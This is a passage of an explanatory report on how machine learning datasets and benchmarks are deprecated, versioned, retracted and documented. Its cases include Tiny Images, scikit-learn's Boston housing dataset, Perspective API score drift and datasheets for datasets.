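If a dataset is lawful in only some countries, the register would list those countries, which would help researchers who want to obey the law. Where appropriate, it would also support geo-fencing, which allows or blocks downloads based on the visitor's apparent location. Geo-fencing is less dependable because it works only on sites that agree to use it, and visitors can disguise their location.

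A register also depends on people checking it, and someone who chose a dataset five years ago has little reason to look up its status again. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates*, a short blog post, describes change notification as a missing piece of data infrastructure and suggests treating datasets like consumer goods, with recalls and safety notices. A register's operators could send such notices, but only to people who had told them which datasets they use.

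Companies could give the scheme some legal force by publicly promising to follow it. Luccioni and colleagues point out that in the United States, the FTC and state attorneys general can generally enforce such a promise under laws against deceptive practices, but only against companies that have made it. The FTC's case against Everalbum was likewise based on what the company had told its customers.

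### Legal risk, delay and unpaid work

Luccioni and colleagues accept vaguer legal reasons because a creator who writes that a dataset broke a privacy law gives useful evidence to anyone who wants to sue. They compare this to how security researchers may withhold details of a software flaw when publishing them would cause more harm.

The exception is reasonable, but it is broad enough to allow a notice as uninformative as MegaFace's. Vague notices also leave users at legal risk. Luccioni and colleagues warn that people may become liable for using a dataset even if they don't know about its legal problems, and cite lawsuits against Google, Microsoft and Amazon over IBM's Diversity in Faces. Creators could reduce the conflict by separating the instruction from the explanation, since they can ask users to stop using a dataset and delete all copies without admitting that anyone broke the law.

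The 30-day notice period before FaceFeels goes offline also leaves the people in the photographs exposed, and the announcement may prompt others to download the files while they can. Luccioni and colleagues reply that the timeline should depend on the harm, with faster action in urgent cases. By that standard, a month seems too long for photographs that people never agreed to share. The lab could stop new downloads on the first day and still give existing users a month to appeal or finish their work.

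Someone also has to answer the emails, judge the appeals and keep the register current. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge this labour, so they want prominent, well-funded conferences and industry bodies to run the register. Being well funded would let these organisations do the work, but it doesn't explain why they would choose to. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) predicts "an uphill battle" for independent data stewards, because funding is hard to find and academics get more credit for record-breaking results than for maintenance. The missing reporting form on ImageNet's website supports this prediction.

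The framework is least effective against private and commercial copies, as Luccioni and colleagues concede. A register would help companies that want to comply and make it harder for others to plead ignorance, but it could not reveal whether a company still had copies on its servers.

### Keeping the evidence

Deleting a dataset can also destroy evidence that auditors need, as with the stroke images. Crawford and Paglen, whom Peng and colleagues quote, argue that if datasets have shaped systems used in everyday life, people need to be able to study "the worldview they normalize". Historians may also want to see which labels researchers once considered normal.

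Crawford and Paglen called for ways to give researchers access to such datasets without perpetuating the harm, and left the details to later work. They did not ask for the datasets to stay on public download pages. Crawford also co-wrote the deprecation framework, whose fifth part supplies some of those details. It treats deprecated datasets as possible research objects, legal evidence and historical records, and recommends that creators decide in advance who may see them.

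Restricted access is a good way to preserve evidence, but in the FaceFeels example the lab chooses its own auditors. A lab worried about its reputation could turn down the researchers most likely to criticise it. A library or another independent holder would have less reason to do so. Restricted access also does not settle the question of consent, since a person who never agreed to appear in a dataset may object to any copy, even a well-guarded one.

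Keeping outdated moral verdicts on invented situations is easier to justify. The verdicts identify nobody, and a future researcher could use them to see how judgments had changed.

### Spreading the responsibility

Peng and colleagues want creators, conferences and users to share responsibility throughout a dataset's life, and they rely less on a new institution. They reason that someone who is not to blame for a harm may still be well placed to reduce it.

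Under this plan, dataset creators should state whether the licence covers trained models, name prohibited uses and keep the documentation somewhere permanent. They should review how people use the data and tighten the terms if necessary. For risky data, they could decide each access request individually. They could also list the kinds of derived dataset that anyone may make and require permission for the rest. If they retract the dataset, they should try to make the retraction visible wherever copies or derived datasets remain.

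Conferences would ask authors which datasets they used, why they chose them and whether they had followed the terms, and could require a check for retractions. Peng and colleagues also tentatively suggest letting researchers submit a plan for a dataset before they collect it, so that reviewers could object while the plan was still easy to change. A reviewer might have questioned DukeMTMC's outdoor filming, for example, although the team had already departed from its ethics board's terms.

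Users would have to read the documentation, judge whether the dataset suits their purpose and identify it clearly in their papers. Clear identification matters for any publication check. Peng and colleagues could not work out which dataset a paper referred to in 42 of 446 cases, and had trouble with roughly 50 more. Conference reviewers, who have less time, would presumably do worse. An honest author can also give the wrong answer after downloading a derived dataset without knowing that its parent has been retracted.

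Peng and colleagues are more doubtful than Luccioni and colleagues about university ethics boards, which they call an imperfect fit for research centred on datasets. They are also franker about the burden on creators, who told them that the field already undervalues making datasets and that further duties might discourage it. Peng and colleagues accept that there is a tension between ethical responsibility and a light workload, and propose more recognition for dataset work, partly through dedicated conference tracks.

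The two plans would work better together than separately. Conferences can ask about retracted datasets without a register, but then every author has to search for scattered notices. If no conference requires anyone to consult the register, few people may read it. Both plans assume goodwill, and Peng and colleagues explicitly leave out callous or malicious users.

### Journal retraction as a model

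Both groups borrow from scientific journals. *Managing Retractions and their Afterlife* (Curty, 2025) summarises the current guidance on retracting articles. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, wants retracted articles to stay available, clearly marked as retracted and with the reason given. NISO, an information standards organisation, recommends watermarks, changed titles and machine-readable records, and says publishers should remove an article only in exceptional cases, such as a court order or a privacy concern.

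Many disputed datasets fall under the privacy exception. A retracted article does harm mainly when readers believe it, so a prominent notice can prevent much of the damage. But a student filmed on the way to class is still exposed even if everyone knows the dataset has been retracted. The journal model therefore works better for datasets with unreliable labels than for those collected without consent. It would work well for a dataset of written descriptions of conduct labeled with outdated moral verdicts, provided the descriptions identify nobody.

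Guidance specifically for datasets from COPE and FORCE11, a group concerned with scholarly communication, is different. It advises repositories to remove a dataset if they can't resolve a legal problem or a risk to people. The dataset's permanent identifier should then lead to a page stating that the data once existed but giving no reasons. This avoids the legal risk of explaining the removal, but it leaves users without the reasons, which Luccioni and colleagues put first in their report.

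Journals have not solved the problem of continued use either. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) randomly sampled 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier and looked them up in OpenAlex, a public index of research. Of the 397 papers it contained, 212 (53 per cent) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median was one such citation, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. Some of the citing works may have been warning readers about the retracted paper.

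OpenAlex had marked 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, so a missing mark was rarely the problem. The mark also tends to be lost when people copy the text. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of research papers used to train language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79 per cent of a sample, Gracia found no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection. A dataset register could fail in the same way if people copied the files without the register's notices.

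These figures may be unreliable. Gracia's study is a preprint by one author, who co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool. An AI model did the readings, and six of the study's controls failed. The citation count is more reliable than the other figures because it relies mainly on records in public databases.

Curty cites another study as a sign that journals are becoming more vigilant. Among papers retracted for randomly generated content, those published before 2020 took an average of 2,248 days to retract, and those published from 2020 to 2023 took 387. Part of that improvement must be only apparent, because when the study appeared in 2024, no paper from the later group was 2,248 days old and the slowest retractions had yet to happen.

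### Thirteen retracted datasets

Curty also examined how repositories treat datasets labelled as retracted. A search of Google Dataset Search for English phrases such as "retracted dataset" produced 40 records in general research repositories, including Figshare and Zenodo. Only 13 contained actual data. The others held supplementary tables and figures from papers. All 13 retractions concerned scientific rigour, so the sample has no case like Tiny Images or DukeMTMC.

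Twelve of the 13 records announced the retraction in the title, and all 13 had a note on the page. The search method nearly guaranteed this result, because searching for "retracted" finds records that contain the word and misses any dataset that disappeared as DukeMTMC did. That limits the comparison with machine learning datasets, whose record looks much worse.

The notes ranged from a single sentence stating that the article had been retracted to an explanation of how the data had gone wrong. Four of the repositories could restrict access, but only OpenICPSR used this to block downloads of a retracted dataset. One record's files had "RETRACTED" added to their names, a simple way to keep the warning attached after a download. No record linked to a repository policy on retracting data. Curty could calculate the delay before retraction for five records, and it ranged from zero to 1,871 days,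 or just over five years.

People had downloaded the 13 datasets 3,593 times in all, but none had more than two citations, and most citations came from the associated papers. Neither count measures use after retraction, because the total includes earlier downloads and a researcher can use data without citing the record.

When a dataset lacks rigour, Curty advises repositories to keep it and mark it clearly as retracted, for auditing and the historical record. They could restrict downloads or show a warning before them, and put the retraction in the title, the recommended citation and the file names. They should also consider notifying sites that host copies, those responsible for related works, and anyone who received the data under controlled access. Curty offers this advice as a starting point for discussion. It is based on 13 records, which are too few to support much more.

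Curty also proposes a shared vocabulary of reasons for retraction, which would let people compare cases and let sites exchange notices automatically. The COPE and FORCE11 guidance already sorts problems into authorship, legal restrictions, rigour and risk. None of these categories clearly fits a moral label that accurately recorded opinion when the annotators gave it but no longer does. "Rigour" would wrongly imply that the annotators had made a mistake, so a shared vocabulary would need a separate term for outdated labels.

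### Benchmarks, and deprecation by outsiders

San Joaquin and colleagues adapted the framework to benchmarks in 2025. Besides semantic drift, they list six reasons to deprecate one:

- Models already score close to the maximum.
- Test material has leaked into training data.
- The mix of classes lets a model score well by favouring the commonest answer.
- Too many labels are wrong.
- The task no longer matters.
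- The benchmark rests on assumptions that no longer hold.

As with drift, they set no thresholds, and they expect precedent to give the criteria their force, as it does in case law.

The larger change San Joaquin and colleagues propose is to let outsiders deprecate a benchmark. A government agency, an industry panel or a public-interest group could publish a list of deprecated benchmarks with a report on each. In one of their scenarios, a university group has run out of money and does not answer a request to deprecate its benchmark, so a safety institute deprecates it. Because outsiders may have motives of their own, developers could appeal to a review board that includes independent experts, and could propose repairing the benchmark instead of fully deprecating it.

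They suggest that the European Union's AI Office could keep such a list for safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Companies with models on the EU market would have to update their published test results by a deadline. The office could still allow researchers and legal investigators to use the old benchmarks.

Deprecation by an outside body would suit moral labels less well, because a government office that declares a moral verdict outdated is taking a side, and an appeal board can't resolve the dispute by checking facts. The office could more safely publish who disagreed with the old verdict and when.

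One of San Joaquin and colleagues' sample reports covers SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix real software faults. The report is invented, but reviewers really had rejected 68.3 per cent of the tasks they examined because of unclear descriptions, unfair tests or other problems. The report gives users six months and directs them to a cleaned version, SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had produced SWE-bench Verified, announced that this version had also lost its value as a measure of coding ability, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. A deprecation report that recommends a replacement may therefore need revising within a year or so.

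### How much of this exists

Some parts of this system already exist. Peng and colleagues noted in 2021 that NeurIPS already had ethics guidelines on the use of datasets and a separate track for papers about them. Curty found that Dryad, a research data repository, had adapted its ethics policy from the COPE and FORCE11 template. Springer Nature retracted papers over the photographs of "autistic" children, but a publication check is supposed to stop such papers before they are published.

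The central register apparently still did not exist in 2025, when Curty described the lack of one as a problem. At that time, Retraction Watch's database, the main list of retracted papers, had four entries for supplementary material, none of them a dataset.

There is even less evidence that the tools change anyone's behaviour. Luccioni and colleagues did not test the report or the register on real users, and San Joaquin and colleagues likewise offer a proposal with sample documents. Neither group reports a conference rejecting a paper for using a deprecated dataset. They also don't survey the rules that conferences now apply, so it is unclear how widely conferences have adopted the tools.

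## Version numbers, permanent identifiers and warning notices

A deprecation report helps only the people who find it. Without a central register, users have to learn a dataset's status from what they already have, such as a citation in a paper, a file on a disk or a line of code that loads the data. Version numbers, permanent identifiers and warning notices are ways to attach the status to those things.

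### How creators fix a version

A version number identifies one exact state of a dataset. It works only if the creators change the number whenever they change a file. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the websites hosting datasets could enforce this by assigning a new number every time a data file changes. The creators also need a change log, a dated list of what they altered and why, which ImageNet's 2021 release lacked.

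A version number in a file's name is weak evidence of which version the file contains, because anyone can rename a file. A checksum, a short string calculated from the file's contents, is better evidence. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different string. If the creators publish a checksum for each version, users can calculate the checksum of an old copy and see which version they have. A mismatch shows only that two files differ, not which is right. Saving the same table in another format also changes the checksum.

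A persistent identifier leads readers to a dataset even after its web address changes. The best-known kind is the DOI (digital object identifier), which journals use for articles. Luccioni and colleagues explain that the identifier stays the same, but the dataset's creators can edit the record behind it, including the web address, and the system tracks their edits. A lab can keep the files on its own website and still register a DOI for them. But if the lab moves the files without updating the record, the DOI leads to a dead page.

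When creators remove a dataset, Luccioni and colleagues want them to put the deprecation report in its place. Longjohn and colleagues would keep the original description there too, which fits the FAIR principle that a dataset's description should stay accessible after the data are gone. The FAIR principles aim to make data easier to find, access, combine and reuse, and Egele and colleagues list them among the main documentation standards.

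### One dataset from release to withdrawal

Suppose a lab releases a dataset called Courtesy, with 10,000 short descriptions of behaviour in shops and on buses, each labelled "acceptable" or "rude". The lab sets aside 2,000 of them for testing, registers a DOI for version 1.0 and publishes the file's checksum. Another team then reports in a paper that its model labelled 84 per cent of the test descriptions correctly, and cites that DOI.

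Six months later the lab discovers that a faulty program swapped the labels on 200 of the test descriptions. It releases a corrected version 2.0 with its own DOI, lists the 200 changes in the log and adds a notice to the page for version 1.0. The old files stay online so readers can still check the paper.

The correction changes the paper's result. Suppose the model answered correctly on 150 of the 200 descriptions with swapped labels but was marked wrong, and answered incorrectly on the other 50 but was marked right. On version 2.0 it gains 150 marks and loses 50, a net gain of 100 out of 2,000. Its score rises by 5 percentage points to 89 per cent, although the model is the same. A second model that scores 87 per cent on version 2.0 would seem to beat the published 84 per cent but has done worse.

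Two years later the lab learns that many of the descriptions came from a private support group whose members could recognise one another. It withdraws both versions, removes the files and asks everyone to delete their copies.

| Stage | Where a citation of version 1.0's DOI leads | Where a bare name and the lab's web address lead |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The page for version 1.0, with its files and checksum | The same files |
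| Correction | The page for version 1.0, with its files, a notice about the 200 labels and a link to version 2.0 | The corrected files, which give a different score for no visible reason |
| Withdrawal | A page without files that keeps the description, log and checksum, gives the reason and asks users to delete copies | An error page |

After a dataset is withdrawn, its checksum can still help someone identify an unexplained file on an old server as a copy, even if the file has been renamed. The checksum no longer matches if anyone has edited the contents, so a checksum for the Duke videos would not have identified the cropped pictures in DukeMTMC-ReID.

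### Different copies under one name

The Iris dataset shows what happens when copies circulate without version numbers. It contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species, and people have used it for decades to test and teach classification. After years of use, researchers discovered that several widely publicised copies disagreed. Longjohn and colleagues reproduce the rows that differ (measurements in centimetres):

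| Flower and measurement | Original | One altered copy | Another altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35th, petal width | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 38th, sepal width | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 38th, petal length | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 90th, petal length | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Longjohn and colleagues conclude that published results on Iris are not necessarily comparable. The practical effect is probably small. The 35th and 38th flowers belong to *Iris setosa*, which nearly any method can tell from the other two species. The 90th flower matters more because a longer petal makes it look like a different species, but one flower in 150 changes a model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Papers sometimes claim improvements of about that size, though, and a reader who sees only the name "Iris" can't tell which copy of the dataset a paper used.

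A correction may also fail to reach users because the corrected dataset has a different name. People use the German Credit dataset to predict whether a bank's customers are good or bad risks, but its documentation mixed up or wrongly described the codes for eight variables. For example, housing code 2 meant that a customer rented a home, but the documentation listed it as the code for owners. Ulrike Groemping worked out the correct codes from papers about the data's origin and contributed a repaired dataset in 2019 under the name South German Credit. Longjohn and colleagues note that machine learning researchers have nonetheless widely used the faulty 1994 dataset.

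ciFAIR, the version of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without the duplicated test images, also failed to replace the originals. Its creators, Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler, did not change the training images, so developers could test existing models on it without retraining them. Luccioni and colleagues attribute the failure to scattered hosting and poor communication about deprecation. Researchers probably also kept using the originals so they could compare new results with old ones.

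Outsiders can't issue a new version of a dataset under its creators' name, so Groemping, Barz and Denzler could not release these repairs as version 2 of the originals, where people were already looking. Outsiders need the creators or the hosting website to post at least a link from the old page to the new one.

Few datasets have the identifiers that would make such links dependable. Luccioni and colleagues cite research that found DOIs for only about 3 per cent of computer vision datasets, most of which were on personal websites. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, because the research repositories Zenodo and Figshare issue DOIs for free. Longjohn and colleagues report that Kaggle and Hugging Face also offer them.

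### Toxicity scores that changed without notice

Some labels come from a service that its owner can change at any time. Perspective API, run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gives a piece of text a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw retrained the underlying model from time to time, so users who sent the same text to the same address later got different scores.

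Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective's scores had changed on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentence openings. Developers ask a language model to continue each opening and then check whether the continuation is toxic. The dataset's creators scored the openings with Perspective before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same text again in February 2023. The number scoring above 0.5, the usual threshold for "toxic", fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 per cent (they report 49). Roughly 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

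These moral labels changed while the text stayed the same, and nobody outside Jigsaw can say why. Opinions about the sentences may have softened, Jigsaw may have corrected a bias, or the new model may give lower scores to everything. The last explanation seems the most likely for much of the change, because the average score of the openings fell from 0.29 to 0.19 and the scores for threats, profanity and flirtation shifted too. A change log could have explained the change.

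The new scores also changed the order of models on HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models. Its operators had scored each model's output when they added the model, so the table mixed results from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed places. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd (first is least toxic) because its share of toxic output fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent.

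Updating only some of the scores can also mislead. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic openings, and many kept the 2020 scores for the openings while scoring new continuations with the current service. Their "toxic" group then contained thousands of openings that the current service scored as non-toxic. Models looked less toxic with these mixed scores than they did when Pozzobon and colleagues scored the openings and continuations at the same time.

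UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had been published only a few months earlier. Its creators had compared it with other methods using scores from an older paper. One measure takes the most toxic of 25 continuations of each opening. On rescoring, UDDIA's result on this measure fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent, but UDDIA compared less favourably with the other methods than in the published results.

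Pozzobon and colleagues ask researchers to release the text their models produce and to record the date on which they scored it. For benchmarks such as HELM, they recommend a control set, a fixed group of texts that the operators score again whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the operators should rescore all earlier models. A control set works somewhat like a checksum for a service whose files users can't inspect, since it can reveal that something has changed, though it can't restore the earlier version.

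Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to rescore anything with it. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model, since slurs and coded insults change, but object that it did so without a change log or any way for users to keep to one version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them all.

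To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. For privacy and licensing reasons they give only the scores and an identifier for each text, so users must fetch the texts from the original datasets, and some have probably disappeared. The scores also reflect the service only as it was when they queried it, so the archive can't show what Perspective would have returned in 2020, except where somebody kept the scores from that time.

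For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend models whose files researchers can download and keep. They also cite the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for testing language models, as a working example of version control. Each test has a version number, and contributors who make a change that affects results must raise the number and record the date and a description of the change.

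### FrontierMath's second version

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, released version 2 of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. According to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the benchmark's problems. Tier 4, the hardest group, now has 43 problems, down from 50.

A percentage score on one version can't be converted into a score on the other. Suppose a model solved 20 of the original 50 problems, or 40 per cent, and the revision had removed seven problems and changed nothing else. If the model had failed all seven, its score would rise to 20 out of 43, or 47 per cent. If it had solved all seven, its score would drop to 13 out of 43, or 30 per cent. Corrections add to the uncertainty, because a model may have given the right answer to a faulty problem and received no credit for it. Two models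 can be compared fairly only if both are run or marked on the same version.

The label "v2" is a warning not to plot the two scores as one line on a graph, but readers lose that warning when someone copies the score into a table headed only "FrontierMath".

### Warnings that meet the user

Papers with Code used to show a warning at the top of its Tiny Images page, which Longjohn and colleagues reproduce as it appeared in 2024: "This dataset has been retracted and should not be used." The text below it cited offensive content as the reason and repeated the creators' request that people stop using the data. Someone who searched for the dataset by name would have learned its status before finding a copy. The warning disappeared in July 2025, when Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed the site. Because a notice on someone else's website can be lost this way, creators have good reason to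 put one behind a DOI as well.

Programmers may never visit a dataset's web page, because they load the data with a line of code. The Boston house prices dataset, with 13 facts about each of 506 areas, was part of the Python library scikit-learn, and anyone could load it with a function called load_boston. Users objected to one of the 13 variables, called B. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset* gives its formula:

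B = 1000 × (proportion of Black residents − 0.63)²

David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld compiled the data in the 1970s to estimate how much people would pay for cleaner air. They assumed that house prices would first fall as the proportion of Black residents rose, because of white buyers' prejudice, but would be higher again where the proportion was very high, because of discrimination in the housing market. Fairlearn, a project on fairness in machine learning, says that they gave no evidence for this curve or for the turning point of 63 per cent. The original proportion also can't always be recovered from B, since 53 and 73 per cent both give a B of 10.

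In July 2017 a user asked scikit-learn's maintainers, in the mailing-list thread *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset* (2017), to replace the Boston data with house prices from Ames, Iowa. Andreas Mueller, one of the maintainers, opposed removal because so many tutorials relied on the Boston data, and added that ignoring racial discrimination was not a good idea either. Tony (2017) replied that the study of racism should not depend on toy datasets for teaching regression, but the dataset stayed in scikit-learn.

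The maintainers returned to the question in 2020. By October, contributors had removed the dataset from scikit-learn's own examples and tests, but the maintainers still had to decide whether to deprecate the loading function, quietly drop it from the documentation, or keep it and explain the ethical problem. Nunez-Iglesias (2020), in *About the Boston housing prices dataset*, argued that a note in the documentation was not enough and that any explanation should appear as a warning when someone ran the function. He described how another library, scikit-image, had retired a test photograph called Lena by warning users and giving them a different picture for two versions, then removing the photograph. Grisel (2020) pointed out in the same discussion that removal would break the examples in books and tutorials that were slow to update.

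The maintainers removed the function in stages. They deprecated it in version 1.0, announced on 24 September 2021 (Jalali, 2021, *scikit-learn 1.0 release*), after which it still worked but produced a warning. The notice in scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.load_boston* explained the problem with B, announced the function's removal in version 1.2 and named two replacements, the Ames data and a set of California house prices. It also included code for fetching the Boston data from the original source, for people who wanted to teach or study the ethical issues. Version 1.2 was released on 8 December 2022 (du Boisberranger, 2022, *scikit-learn 1.2 release*). Since then, a program that uses load_boston stops with an error that explains the removal.

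Users had more than 14 months to change their code. The notice covered much of what Luccioni and colleagues ask for in a deprecation report, and the maintainers didn't need to know who the users were, because the warning appeared when people ran the function. People who stayed on an older version or loaded the data from another source didn't see it. Users can also switch such warnings off, as the sample code on scikit-learn's page did, just below a comment saying that readers should probably not use the dataset.

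Fairlearn adopted the dataset as teaching material and shows a warning by default, which users can turn off with one setting. Fairlearn's page dates scikit-learn's phase-out to June 2020, which can't be right because the maintainers were still debating it that October. Neither project reports how many people stopped using the data because of a warning.

The same scikit-learn page also records that in version 0.20 the maintainers corrected one wrong value, the crime rate in the 446th row. A paper that used the Boston data through scikit-learn therefore needs to give the library's version number, because the dataset had none of its own.

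### Can metadata record "deprecated, and why"?

A warning that only people can read doesn't help a program that downloads hundreds of datasets automatically. Such programs rely on metadata, the structured description that accompanies the files. Croissant, a format for machine learning datasets that the industry consortium MLCommons published in 2024, has fields for the version number and for each file's checksum. Under its numbering rules, the last part of the version number changes if only the packaging is different, the middle part if the creators add data, and the first part if they change or remove existing data. Correcting 200 labels in Courtesy therefore calls for version 2.0, even if they are a small share of the dataset.

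Croissant 1.0 has no field of its own for deprecation. It builds on schema.org, a general vocabulary for describing web pages, which has a status property with "Obsolete" among its suggested values. Dataset creators could use that property, but a program that reads only Croissant's own fields may ignore it.

Two older standards come closer to providing a warning that software can act on. DataCite, which registers DOIs for research data, lets creators record that a newer dataset has made theirs obsolete, or the date they withdrew it. Its guidance recommends describing the reason. DCAT, a standard for data catalogues, has a status field that can be set to "deprecated" and another field for notes on what changed between versions. A program could therefore read that a dataset is deprecated and refuse to load it. But the reason would be in ordinary prose, so the program could not reliably tell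 whether it was a privacy breach or an expired grant.

All these fields describe a dataset or a version as a whole. If opinion has shifted on 200 of Courtesy's 10,000 verdicts, marking the entire version "deprecated" would warn users away from 9,800 verdicts that nobody disputes, but leaving it unmarked would give them no warning about the 200. The creators would have to record the status beside each verdict in the data file.

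## Datasheets and dates for labels

Few dataset creators record a status for each label. If they record anything about the age of their data, it is usually in a document that covers the whole dataset. The two best-known formats for such a document are the datasheet, which suits any kind of data, and the data statement, which is meant for language data.

### What creators answer in a datasheet

Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for datasets. Its datasheet is a list of questions in seven sections: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing (which includes cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. Creators read most of the questions before collecting data and answer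 them later in prose. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the answers because they want creators to think about their choices as well as report them.

Gebru and her colleagues refined the questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" over about two years. They wrote trial datasheets for two existing datasets, one of them Labeled Faces in the Wild, and tested the questions with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread those questions across the other sections.

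Several questions concern how a dataset will age:

| Section | What creators should state |
|---|---|
| Composition | Known errors; whether the dataset relies on outside material, such as web pages, and whether that material will stay the same |
| Collection | When they collected the data, and when people originally produced them, if the two differ (as with old news articles downloaded recently) |
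| Maintenance | Who maintains the dataset and how to reach them; whether a list of corrections exists; who will update the dataset, how often, and how they will tell users; whether older versions will stay available and, if not, how users will learn that they are obsolete |

A complete datasheet would have helped in some of the cases described earlier. Someone who had downloaded DukeMTMC with a datasheet would still have had a contact address after the website vanished. But the maintenance section only describes plans, which may not be carried out. ImageNet's team announced a form for reporting offensive categories, and there is no sign that it exists. Creators can also report only what they know. Gebru and colleagues ask whether a dataset contains anything offensive. That question might have prompted the creators of Tiny Images to look, but they said they had been unaware of the slurs, so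 they could also have honestly answered no.

In their questions on labelling, Gebru and colleagues ask whether anyone labelled the data and how, whether the creators kept the raw data, and whether their software is available, but not when the annotators gave their labels. A careful creator might mention this under the collection period, but another could answer every question without giving the year of any label.

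### Data statements and the people who judged

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Bender and Friedman were concerned that developers use language from one population to build technology for another. A data statement therefore describes the speakers or writers, including their age, gender, race or ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic status. It also gives similar details about the annotators and records when and where the language was produced. One template based on the scheme, *datastatement template*, also has a place for the background of whoever wrote the annotators' guidelines. This is useful for moral labels because if the guidelines tell annotators to count all swearing as rude, the guideline writer has partly decided how a sentence with a swear word is labeled.

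Labels need a description of the annotators as well as a date, because a change in who the annotators are can look like a change in opinion. Suppose 70 per cent of people under 30 find an act acceptable, but only 40 per cent of older people do. If four-fifths of a panel are under 30, 64 per cent of its members will find the act acceptable (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40). If only one-fifth are, 46 per cent will. If a dataset's creator used the first kind of panel in 2015 and the second in 2025, the majority label would change from acceptable to unacceptable even though nobody had changed their mind.

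McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, set out the current version of the scheme, which has 17 elements, including one on maintenance. The dataset and the data statement each get a version number and a date, and every new version of the dataset needs a new version of the statement. Version numbers and dates also help when the documentation itself ages. McMillan-Major and Bender ask creators to check whether their words for groups of people might seem diminishing, and a term that passes that check today may not pass in 2040.

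Two of their other recommendations would suit old datasets well. Creators should write a statement even when information is missing, and say explicitly when they don't know something. They should also put a short summary of the statement and a link to it in the documentation of any system trained on the data. People who download a trained model may never see the dataset's own documents. They are more likely to see a model card, which describes how the model performs. *Right the docs* (2023), a study of voice datasets, contrasts model cards with datasheets and data statements, which describe what went into the model.

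### How often creators answer

Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, measured how often published descriptions of datasets contain this kind of information. They collected 4,041 papers published between 2015 and June 2023 in *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, two journals that specialise in such descriptions. They compared these with 232 papers from the 2021 to 2023 datasets track of the NeurIPS conference. A program built around a language model searched the full text for each kind of information.

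| Information | Journal papers | NeurIPS papers |
|---|---|---|
| Any maintenance policy | 0.4% | 54% |
| Limits on how far the data generalise | 8% | 65% |
| Context of the language (language datasets only) | 18% | 72% |
| Who the annotators were (annotated datasets only) | 3.6% | 2.2% |

The 0.4 per cent represents 17 papers. Most of them only gave an update schedule or described sensor upkeep, so plans for deprecation must have been extremely rare. The NeurIPS figure is much higher, at 54 per cent, but the researchers put maintainers, corrections, updates and deprecation into one category and counted a paper if it contained any relevant information. A paper could apparently qualify by naming a maintainer, so the share with a plan for deprecation is probably well below 54 per cent.

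NeurIPS encourages authors to attach documentation in a format such as the datasheet, and 91 per cent of the papers had an attachment. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that researchers follow submission guidelines. That is plausible, but people who publish in a track for machine learning datasets may document them better anyway. Encouragement did little to improve the description of annotators. Nearly all the NeurIPS datasets had some annotation, but only about five papers (2.2 per cent) described the annotators. In the journals, the share rose from 1.5 per cent in 2015 to 9.8 per cent in the first half of 2023.

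The study has no category for the date of the labels, so it can't show how many creators give one. The annotator profile the researchers recommend to journals covers the annotators' number, demographics, pay and qualifications, but not when they did the work. The researchers do want creators to restate their maintenance and deprecation plans with every version. Because a journal article is fixed once it appears, they suggest that journals let authors update dataset descriptions, as some already do for software.

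In a smaller study, *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (2024), Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues examined the quality of the answers more closely. They scored the documentation of 25 randomly chosen datasets from the same NeurIPS track on 19 points, drawn largely from archives and data curation (the management of data for long-term use). Six datasets had no datasheet or similar document, and the documents for the other 19 all had faults. Some creators had altered the standard form and left out important details, and some had given answers that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

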